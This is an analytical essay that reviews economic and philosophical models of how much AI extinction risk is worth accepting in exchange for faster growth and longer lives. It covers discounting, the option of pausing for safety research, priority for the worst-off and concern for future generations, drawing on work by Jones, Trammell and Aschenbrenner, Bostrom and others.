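The example shows that the cutoff can be large even if the population doesn't grow forever. But 50% is far below 91%, so the higher cutoff depends heavily on permanent growth. The 50% cutoff also depends on births holding steady. If people who lived twice as long had half as many children, the population would stay at 10 billion, total wellbeing would not change, and the planner would accept no risk.

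In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains when the discount rate doesn't affect such a calculation. If a risky technology multiplies wellbeing at every future date by the same factor k, the future is worth k times as much at any discount rate, and the planner should accept the technology if the chance of survival is above 1/k. If k is 2, that chance must be above 50%. Ord finds it a little disconcerting that a tenfold improvement would justify a 90% chance of extinction.

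Longer lives don't quite meet his condition, because they add nothing on the first day. In the steady-state example, people who would have died at 100 now live on, so nobody dies for a century and the population rises gradually from 10 to 20 billion. Taking that rise into account, a planner who discounts at 1% would accept a risk of 39%, and one who discounts at 3% would accept 24%.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) objects to the constant birth rate from the opposite direction. An AI that can double lifespans could presumably also raise the number of births, so harsimony replaces b − m with a single population growth rate. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with that rate. In Jones's singularity case, each additional tenth of a percentage point of growth raises the acceptable risk by 4.6 percentage points, until the planner would accept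 any risk. If the population grows at 1% without AI and 2% with it, harsimony's version gives an acceptable risk of 52%.

To limit this, harsimony makes extra people count for less as the population grows, just as extra dollars count for less as people get richer. Valuing the logarithm of population gives a cutoff of 36%, while applying the CRRA formula to population gives 8%. The 36% deserves little weight because the logarithm of one is zero, which makes a world with a single survivor worth no more than extinction. Under the logarithm, going from one person to two also matters as much as going from four billion to eight billion. The 8% is more informative. At today's population, additional people add almost nothing in that version, so the whole medical gain disappears and the cutoff is close to Jones's 7.1% for a singularity without new medicine.

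That goes too far, since someone who sees little value in adding another billion people to the world may still think it very important to cure the people already in it. Neither the original formula nor harsimony's can represent that view, because both treat a prevented death as one more member of the population. Jones's revised version can, because it adds up whole lives, so it is the better guide for anyone who wants the medicine because people will otherwise die. For a 10% cut in mortality, it gives a cutoff of about 7%, assuming γ = 2, discount rates of 1% and a steady number of births.

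### A tenth of the population, or a 10% chance of extinction

Jones raises the objection that many people would not equate a 10% risk of extinction with the death of 10% of humanity, as his planner does. The planner equates them partly because everyone now alive has the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. The planner also counts later generations, and here the constant birth rate matters again. If a tenth of the population dies, the survivors have a tenth fewer children, and there are a tenth fewer people at every later date, which is the same expected loss as from a 10% risk of extinction.

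Real populations can recover from a disaster that leaves survivors. At current birth and death rates, the world's population would return to its former size in about 13 years. If resources or living space eventually limit the population, the long-term number of people might be the same as if the disaster had never happened. Because no such recovery is possible after extinction, anyone who values later generations has a reason to consider the 10% chance of extinction worse, even if they have no special attachment to humanity as a species.

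Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how the difference between individual death and human extinction depends on what people care about. Let m be the yearly chance of dying individually and M the yearly chance that everyone dies. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts the future at approximately m + M, so the two risks are interchangeable. Someone who cares about a whole family line discounts at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, this rate is M. In that case, with m at 1% and M at 0.1%, the selfish person's rate is 1.1% and the family's is 0.1%. They also consider what natural selection would favour. A child carries about half of each parent's genes, so children only partly make up for a parent's death, and individual deaths still matter somewhat.

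For someone who thinks in terms of a family line, ordinary deaths matter less but extinction does not, so the medicine justifies less risk. Growiec and Prettner also consider a planner who cares about average wellbeing at each date and ignores population size. Lower mortality has no value to that planner, so the acceptable risk under Jones's formula is again 4.9%. A planner halfway between average and total wellbeing would accept a 17% risk if the population would have been constant without AI.

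Few parents would agree that having children makes their own deaths from cancer unimportant, so the family view probably undervalues medicine. In the other direction, extinction would leave no one to mourn, unlike a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left billions of people grieving. Most people would still think extinction worse. With L, the extra loss from extinction, still set at 325, the cutoff falls from 9.7% to 5.1% for a 10% cut in mortality, and from 19.9% to 11.0% for a halving that arrives after 30 years.

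### Waiting for a safer AI

Every cutoff so far applies to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Ord compares this to someone dying of thirst who would pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, which still isn't a good price if a shop nearby sells water for a dollar. He notes that people who worry about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, not to give it up.

Houlden extends Jones's model to include such pauses, but only for growth, with no medical gain. In most of his cases, a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its level loses more in delayed growth than it gains in safety. Medical gains make the loss from waiting larger. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, ignoring the risk, a year's delay loses 0.19% of the value of the future when AI brings only growth, and 0.64% when it also halves mortality. Even so, if the risk of extinction is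 10%, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 9.5% or less.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Houlden considers a risk that falls by about 10% of its current level in each year of the pause. With that decline and a starting risk of 10%, the best wait in Jones's one-time gamble is about 23 years if AI brings only growth and about six years if it also halves mortality. After six years, the risk is a little over 5%. So even a planner who expects AI to halve mortality, and who would accept a 29% risk if the only alternative were never to use AI, should wait if a few years of work can halve a 10% risk. Houlden adds that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that people would have to use the time for safety research.

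## Why a richer, longer-lived society may prefer slower growth

A dangerous AI is more attractive if it might lengthen people's lives, but people who already live longer have less reason to want one, at least if it offers only more consumption. A rich person who expects to live to 200 has more to lose in a catastrophe than people do today, and gains less from another rise in income. Economists developed this argument before applying it to AI, while trying to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health.

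### Health care as a luxury

In 2007 Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked how much a country should spend on health to make total wellbeing as large as possible. In their simplest model, each person divides an income between health care, h, and all other consumption, c. Health care lengthens life, and lifetime wellbeing is the number of years a person lives times their wellbeing in each year. The best division satisfies

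h / c = η × v

Again, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. As an illustration, suppose η is 0.03. With γ at 2 and v at 6, health spending should equal 18% of other consumption, or about 15% of all spending. If other consumption doubles, v rises to 13 and health spending should rise to 28% of all spending.

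The share stops rising if medicine runs out of ways to lengthen life. Using American data for 1950 to 2000, Hall and Jones estimate that a 1% increase in health resources cuts deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide by 0.25% to 0.4% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04% among the oldest. These estimates depend on their assumption that better technology and higher spending caused two-thirds of the fall in mortality.

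Even with such weak returns in old age, the best share of US GDP to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050 in most of the simulations, and ranges from 23% to 45% across all the scenarios. The actual share was 5.2% in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. The best share rises quickly when γ is high, and falls over time when γ is close to 1. Despite this spending, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years in 2050, less than five years more than in 2000, so in this theory a rich society will give up a great deal of consumption for a few more years of life.

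Health spending has since risen, as the theory predicted, but its share remains well below 30%. In a later research summary, also called *Life and Growth*, Jones puts the American share at more than 17% and notes that the share has risen in every OECD country with data for the period. Features peculiar to American insurance are unlikely to explain such a widespread rise. But within the United States, people with 10% more income spend much less than 10% more on health, which is evidence against the theory. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits how far patients can choose their own spending. They may be right, but the support for the theory then comes mainly from national trends, which could have other causes.

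### From health spending to growth

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, moves from how a society should spend its income to how fast that income should grow. Jones (2013), in a draft of the same paper, begins with a "Russian roulette" model in which each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. The generation should go ahead if, approximately,

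g > [π / (1 − π)] × v

The planner in Jones's later work uses almost the same rule to decide when to turn off the AI. If γ is below 1, v does not rise as people get richer, so a gamble that is worth taking at first remains worth taking. If γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising and growth eventually stops.

Jones illustrates this condition only with a diagram, but it can be worked out in numbers. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and that v is 6 today. Growth should then stop when consumption reaches about 2.9 times today's level if γ = 2, or 1.75 times if γ = 3. If γ = 1, consumption would first have to rise about a million-fold. So growth can end even when wellbeing has no ceiling, as with γ = 1, but in practice such a society would hardly ever reach that point.

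The roulette model leaves out research that makes life safer. Jones's fuller model has two kinds of ideas, those that raise consumption and those that save lives, such as new drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Society decides how to divide its scientists and workers between the two kinds. β is the percentage by which mortality falls when people buy 1% more life-saving goods. The best policy in the long run depends on how γ compares with 1 + β.

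| Condition | Where scientists and workers should go | Growth of ordinary consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 + β | More and more into saving lives | Slower than it could be |
| γ equal to 1 + β | Fixed shares in each | As fast as it could be |
| γ below 1 + β | More and more into consumption | As fast as it could be |

As medicine improves, fewer deaths remain to prevent, so further life-saving research becomes less useful, and this happens faster when β is high. But each life also becomes more valuable relative to consumption, which makes the research more useful, and a high γ speeds up this effect. Jones finds estimates of β between about 0.1 and 0.3, so any γ above roughly 1.3 would favour saving lives. For a range of plausible values, consumption should then grow at between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate, averaging 56%.

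GDP growth does not slow in this model because GDP includes life-saving goods. In one of Jones's simulations, the growth of ordinary consumption eventually falls to 1.3% a year while GDP per person grows at 3.2%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that growth here only competes with safety for researchers and is not itself harmful. The fuller model therefore supports moving AI research towards medicine and safety, and only the roulette version supports stopping.

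The two versions differ because mortality depends on the economy's growth rate in the roulette model and on the stock of life-saving technology in the other. Jones says economists have little information about which assumption is better. For AI, the answer presumably depends on whether the main danger comes from developing new systems or from having too little protection against them.

Research has shifted towards health. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to 25% in 2007, and its share across eight rich countries rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for about 4% of American patents in 1963 and more than 13% in 1999. Jones cautions that researchers may be following health spending, which could have risen for other reasons.

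### A second gamble

Suppose a society has already halved its mortality rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a new technology would raise growth from 2% to 10% with no further medical gain. We can calculate the risk cutoff for this case from the formula in Jones's AI paper, though he does not report it. At γ = 2, total wellbeing has a ceiling of 466.7. Faster growth cuts the shortfall from 28.6 to 8.7, which raises total wellbeing by 19.9 to 458.0. The risk cutoff is therefore 4.3%, compared with 4.9% when mortality was 1%.

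If people are also five times richer, each shortfall is a fifth as large. The gain is then only 4.0 on a total of 464.9, and the cutoff is about 0.9%. The table also gives this calculation for γ = 3.

| Society that faces the gamble | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption, mortality 1% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Today's consumption, mortality 0.5% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Five times today's consumption, mortality 1% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
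| Five times today's consumption, mortality 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.06% |

Wealth is the main reason a richer, longer-lived society may prefer slower growth. Longer lives matter less because they give people more years to lose but also more years in which to enjoy faster growth. The first effect is slightly larger because ordinary growth would make people rich in the later years of a long life anyway.

A society growing at 10% a year would become five times richer in about 16 years. So if the first gamble succeeded, within a generation the people who had accepted a 29% risk of extinction for growth and medicine together should refuse a 1% risk for more growth alone. If the second technology also halved mortality again, to 0.25%, they would accept a risk of up to 17%. In this model, wealth and long life make people unwilling to risk extinction for more consumption, but not always for even longer lives.

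### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's AI model, a society that chooses not to use AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject that assumption. If dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing is still at risk from it. They find that the growth rate that minimises total existential risk is typically above zero, and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk.

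The first reason is that risk accumulates the longer humanity stays in a dangerous stage of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 9.5% if the stage lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50. If humanity never leaves it, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that a shock that set the world back to its state in 1924 might lower the yearly risk at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again as technology advanced.

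Their second reason is the effect of wealth on safety. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the yearly risk. A poor society gives up nothing, so risk rises as technology advances. A richer society values its future more and its marginal consumption less, so it begins to give up consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have long used it to describe pollution. When γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or below, even the planner's best policy eventually leads to catastrophe.

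In both theories, when γ is above 1, people become more willing to trade consumption for safety as they get richer. In Jones's roulette model, the only way they can become safer is to stop research, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model they can spend money on safety directly, and growth provides that money.

The size of the benefit matters when the faster growth comes from a dangerous AI. In an example with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put humanity's chance of long-term survival at about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. An AI that delivered this leap would therefore reduce the chance of survival if its own extinction risk were more than about 1.1%.

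Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the risk from developing a technology, as opposed to having it. If each experiment is equally dangerous regardless of how many run at once, speed doesn't change the total risk. Jones's models use this assumption, so stopping avoids the risk from the remaining experiments, but running them sooner is no worse than running them later. If simultaneous experiments make one another more dangerous, faster growth can raise the total risk, although good policy may offset this.

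Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth has three further conditions. First, all technologies must speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates, protective measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Second, governments must respond sensibly to risk, at least eventually. Third, safety spending must be able to outpace the danger, so that the yearly risk would fall if society devoted all the proceeds of new technology to safety. According to a forum summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. Risk in that model came from consumption, but in practice the worst risks plausibly come from technology, which consuming less may do little to control. The later model ties risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers the criticism, but it still depends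 on the assumption that giving up consumption can buy enough protection.

Some readers have drawn a broader conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business article, tells executives that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

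The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the distinction between the two kinds of risk to AI. Slowing down adds months of danger from the models already in use and leaves the danger of each step to a stronger model unchanged. Delay therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra time produces useful safety research. Gan considers an 18-month race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure he takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. An AI company could instead begin by putting all its computing power into safety research, then follow the original development path up to a year late. As its computing power grew, it could keep up the original pace while still devoting much of that power to safety. If safety research is just productive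 enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the 8% is what a slowdown could achieve under favourable conditions.

The cutoff is much higher if background risk is added to Jones's formula and AI reduces that risk. For the richer, longer-lived society with γ at 2, the cutoff for growth alone is 0.9%. If that society also faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes and AI leaves that risk unchanged, the cutoff stays at 0.9%. It rises to 4.0% if AI immediately halves the risk and to 7.1% if AI removes it. Much of Jones's disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is therefore about an empirical question, whether faster AI development would make the world safer from other dangers.

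### Whether the value of life outpaces income

Both theories depend on the value of life rising faster than consumption. Jones (2013) reports that two studies of changes over time, one by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn and one by James Hammitt and colleagues, found that the value of life rose about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of around 2. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy's survey of many studies found that it rises more slowly than income. If so, a year of life becomes worth less relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should become less cautious about taking risks for growth.

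More recent figures don't resolve the conflict. *When GDP Misleads*, a preliminary set of slides by Trammell and Jones from March 2026, combines Costa and Kahn's estimates for 1940 to 1980 with the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. Over the whole period, the value of a statistical life grew by 2.2% a year after inflation, hardly faster than the 2% the slides give for consumption. It grew about twice as fast as consumption before 1980, but has grown by only 0.4% a year since. Some of the slowdown may be due to the change of source. Still, the support for a γ of 2 comes almost entirely from the earlier decades.

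There is less evidence on lifespan. In theory, and in Hall and Jones's model, someone who expects to live longer should pay more to avoid dying now. But American life expectancy rose by only about 6% between 1950 and 1975, while the value of a statistical life roughly tripled between 1950 and 1980. Longer lives can explain only a small part of that increase, and nobody has observed how people value safety when they expect to live to 200.

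The falling value of extra consumption is also in doubt. Trammell and Jones (2026), in the paper that followed the slides, use the value of a statistical life to estimate how much better life has become. What people will pay to avoid a small risk of death depends on the wellbeing they expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the wellbeing they get from an extra dollar. The interest rate indicates how quickly the second quantity changes, because people who expect an extra dollar to matter much less to them in future will save only if the return is high. This gives a simple rule:

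growth of lifetime wellbeing = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

The slides put growth in lifetime wellbeing from 1940 to 2024 at 6.0% + 1.0% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, using figures not adjusted for inflation. Over 84 years, that compounds to roughly a sevenfold increase. The paper's summary gives a rise of more than fivefold. Applying a standard formula with a fixed ceiling to the growth of consumption gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling.

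Small changes in the interest rate can reverse the result. Each extra percentage point lowers the estimated annual growth of wellbeing by one point. If the right rate is four points above the return on US Treasury bills, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Few people would believe that, but the method can establish little until economists agree on which rate to use. Even in the slides' main calculation, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980.

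If the ceiling has risen, people have more to lose than the standard formula implies, but they also have more to gain from further invention. The second effect could easily be larger. The richer, longer-lived society with a cutoff of 0.9% would be justified in accepting a risk of 9.9% for an AI that also raised the ceiling by a tenth. Rich people therefore have a much stronger reason to be cautious about an AI that produces more of the same goods than about one that invents better ones.

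## Life-expectancy calculations for people alive today

Bostrom asks only whether people alive today could expect to live longer if someone launched a superintelligence that might kill them all. Unlike Jones, he leaves out consumption and future people. His answer doesn't require an estimate of the dollar value of a life, and it appears to justify far higher risks than Jones's models do.

### Forty years or 1,400

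Bostrom estimates that, without superintelligence, the average person alive today has 40 years left. This is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average, and most deaths would come from accidents and violence. He calls this estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

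Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching immediately then gives a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. A person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years without superintelligence and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with it, so launching is better if

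x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom reports the first and last rows below. The other two follow from his formula.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Cutoff, same quality of life | Cutoff, life twice as good | Cutoff, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 80 years | 50.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| 400 years | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

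In the top row, medicine improves but ageing continues, so people gain only 20 years. The second row matches Jones's example of a doubled lifespan with no discounting, which also gave 50%. The two methods give the same result when the medical gain is the same, and most of the gap between 50% and 97% comes from Bostrom's assumption that ageing stops. If medicine instead halved the death rate at every age, adding about eight years to a life, the cutoff would be 17%.

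### Discounting later years

Nearly all of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so the result is sensitive to discounting. With a discount rate of ρ, the cutoff becomes

x < 1 − [q₀ × (m₁ + ρ)] / [q₁ × (m₀ + ρ)]

If quality stays the same, the cutoff falls from 97% to 69% at a discount rate of 1%, to 44% at 3% and to 32% at 5%. It falls because later years count for less. At 3%, 1,400 years are worth only 33 years lived now, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. Bostrom does not give these cutoffs, but his tables agree with them. At 3%, with no prospect of making the AI safer, the best choice in his model is to launch if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cutoff at 3% would be 72%.

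Even 44% is probably too high for a typical person. The formula assumes that someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But most people in their thirties are nearly certain to survive the next two decades, which count most after discounting. If a person would otherwise die exactly 40 years from now, the years at stake are worth 23 after discounting instead of 18, and the cutoff is 28%.

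A discount rate of 3% a year is steep for years of one's own life. At that rate, a 33-year-old would value the year after their 73rd birthday at only 30% of the coming year.

### Whether extra years lose value

A person might also value each added year less the more years they already have, regardless of when those years come. Jones does not model this, but Bostrom allows for it. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and that many would still refuse if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

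He applies the CRRA formula to years of life, so the value of t years is proportional to t^(1−γ). Here γ measures how fast additional years lose value and is unrelated to the γ for consumption. His middle value for it is 0.26. Doubling a person's remaining years then multiplies their value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, so a coin flip between doubling those years and losing them all is worth less than keeping them. Winning would have to multiply the remaining years by about 2.6 to make the flip worth taking.

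If Bostrom's 1,400 years are not discounted, a γ of 0.26 lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 93%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of γ and for smaller gains.

| γ for years of life | Cutoff, 40 years become 60 | Cutoff, 40 years become 80 | Cutoff, 40 years become 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 26% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 13% | 51% |
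| 0.9 | 4% | 7% | 30% |

At 0.26, a person refuses the coin flip but would accept a 40% chance of death for a doubled life. Many people who dislike the coin flip would presumably dislike that gamble too. Someone who would risk no more than 10% to double their remaining years has a γ of about 0.85, and would accept 42% for the 1,400 years. The coin flip shows that extra years lose value for most people, but it is compatible with a much faster loss than Bostrom assumes. (At 1 or above, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so the person would refuse any risk at all.)

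Bostrom's figure comes from health economics. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) fitted curves to the value people place on different lengths of life in various states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006) found that a power formula like the one above predicted choices best overall. Bostrom says estimates of the exponent 1 − γ typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, which puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35. As γ rises across that range, the cutoff for 1,400 years falls from 95% to 90%.

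These estimates concern ordinary human lifespans, and the choice of formula matters a great deal when they are extrapolated to 1,400 years. Under the power formula, value rises without limit as life gets longer. Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, under which value approaches a ceiling. If the exponential curve has the same curvature at 40 years as the power curve with γ = 0.26, then 40 years provide 23% of the greatest possible value, and someone with 40 years left should not accept a risk of death above 77%, even to live for ever. Bostrom instead matches the two curves at a much longer lifespan, so the exponential curve is almost straight over the first 40 years, and he finds broadly similar results for both.

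In his main models he applies the curvature after discounting. With a 3% discount rate and γ at 0.26, the cutoff is 35% if quality stays the same and 61% if it doubles. Using both adjustments may count some impatience twice, since people may value a longer life less than proportionally partly because the extra years come later. A reader could reasonably use either adjustment alone, and the discount rate makes by far the larger difference.

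### How long people want to live

Some people think that it is bad to die before about 70 but that living much longer makes a person no better off. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to treatment. Unlike the full cup, a fair innings would grow if everyone began living to 500.

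The acceptable risk depends heavily on how long a person wants to live. Take a 33-year-old who expects to die at 73, doesn't discount, and expects life to be no better after the launch. If they want to live to 120 and see no value in years beyond that, they should accept a risk of up to 53%. The maximum falls to 39% if they want to reach 100, and to 28% if 90 is enough. If 73 is enough, they should accept no risk, because they would gain no years they want from the launch.

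Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the misfortunes that now come with it. Old people often live with several diseases, pain, loneliness and a loss of independence, so more years like that may understandably have limited appeal. He sees no reason why a healthy 70-year-old, with friends and family who can also expect long lives, should value the next year less than a 30-year-old does.

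He supports this with a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over, at several medical centres, how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up one month at most. The people who might have had to make decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how reluctant they would be to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time when asked again.

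This is good evidence that many old and sick people want to go on living, but not that they would want centuries more or would gamble to get them. It also weakens another part of Bostrom's argument. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values a year in their present health at 11/12 or more of a year in excellent health, so perfect health would make their life at most 9% better. At a 3% discount rate, a 9% improvement raises the cutoff from 44% to 49%, while the doubling in quality raises it to 72%. For that patient, the doubling would have to come mainly from something other than health, such as wealth, company or new abilities.

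### Who gains most

The 40 years are an average, and most people have more or fewer years left. The table shows the cutoffs for people with different numbers of years left, if a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years.

| Years left without superintelligence | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff at 3%, same chance of death each year | Cutoff at 3%, death at the expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
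| 5 | 99.6% | 87% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 76% | 73% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 62% | 54% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 44% | 28% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 34% | 15% |

Without discounting, almost everyone has the same interest. At a 3% discount rate, a 30% risk would be a good bet for someone with 20 years left to live but a terrible one for someone with 60. Since a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, no single limit on acceptable risk can suit them both.

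Bostrom adds that people whose lives are now poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. At a 3% discount rate, if the average person would accept a 44% risk, his formula implies that someone with half the average quality of life would accept 72%, provided both could expect the same life after the launch. Misery may well justify taking more risk, but low income is a doubtful proxy for misery. Someone with little money can value their life as highly as anyone else, in which case the formula gives them no reason to accept a greater risk of losing it.

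In Bostrom's models where people can wait while AI becomes safer, the best delay is usually between a few months and a few years. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, the best approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is generally to develop general AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

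### Priority for the worst-off

Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain, and the old and the sick are also the least able to wait.

Suppose half the population has exactly 10 years left to live, the other half has exactly 60, and everyone discounts at 3%. The cutoff is 44% if each person counts equally and 54% if the first group's years count double. The second group's own cutoff is only 15%, so the extra weight moves the decision further from what is good for that group.

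Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this is not enough to let their people wait longer for AI than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years among people alive today is much narrower, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

It is harder to say who is worst off in terms of lifespan itself. Bostrom considers four answers.

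| What makes a person badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim merely because they have lived less so far. He finds the third answer more plausible, because under it the two are equally unfortunate. In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, today's children will live longer in total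 than people who are now about 80, so the third answer gives older people more weight.

Bostrom's weights rank people by how they would fare without superintelligence. But if the launch goes wrong, a child who dies at ten has had one of the shortest lives of anyone, and has lost much more than someone who dies at 85 in the same disaster. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out should count the child's death especially heavily. This is a reason for caution that the weights leave out, and it could outweigh Bostrom's argument for speed when the risk is high.

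### A 97% risk and the deaths of 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of extinction can also represent the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A reader objected online that the basic calculation would then justify a monstrous bargain, in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader added that anyone who cares about later generations should find a 97% chance of extinction even worse, because the 3% who survive the bargain could have descendants.

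Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, so he goes on to more complicated models. He also distinguished between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery also gives some people centuries and others nothing, which is objectionable to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

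The first reply is fair, but as the reader pointed out, it does not remove the problem, because the later models also allow large risks. A 44% cutoff would permit killing 44% of people to benefit the rest. The distinction between killing and letting die is more promising, but it is unclear whether it helps here. Launching a system believed to have a 44% chance of killing everyone is an act, and the people it killed would not otherwise have died of it. The equality argument does separate the two cases, since extinction treats everyone alike, but few people would see that as a point in favour of extinction.

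### Children, posterity and consent

Bostrom's calculation gives no value to the survival of humanity after everyone now alive has died. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a forerunner of Bostrom's timing models, Binder (2021) found that this omission can change how much risk is acceptable. Deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. One worrying consequence is that better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk, because they could tempt such people to deploy AGI.

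Adding concern for posterity to Bostrom's formula lowers the cutoff by an amount that depends on the discount rate. At a 3% rate, the cutoff falls from 44% to 28% if people value the continuation of humanity as much as the rest of their own lives, and to 7% if they value it ten times as much. Without discounting, valuing posterity as much as one's own remaining 40 years lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 94%, because the prospect of 1,400 years of life outweighs both.

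Concern for future generations has a larger effect when the launch can be delayed. Another reader reran Bostrom's undiscounted timing model for a launch that carries a 20% risk today, with the risk falling by 10% each year. People who care only about themselves would do best to wait eight months, when the risk is still about 19%, and could then expect to live 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

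Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a parent, so Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That seems right for the launch date, but most parents also hope that their children will have children. If extinction would defeat that hope, it would harm people alive today, even on a view that gives no weight to the unborn.

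In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, Häggström guesses that most would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. He cites no survey. A proponent of the gamble could say that such people have not thought it through, but Häggström considers overriding them unacceptably paternalistic when a mistake would kill everyone.

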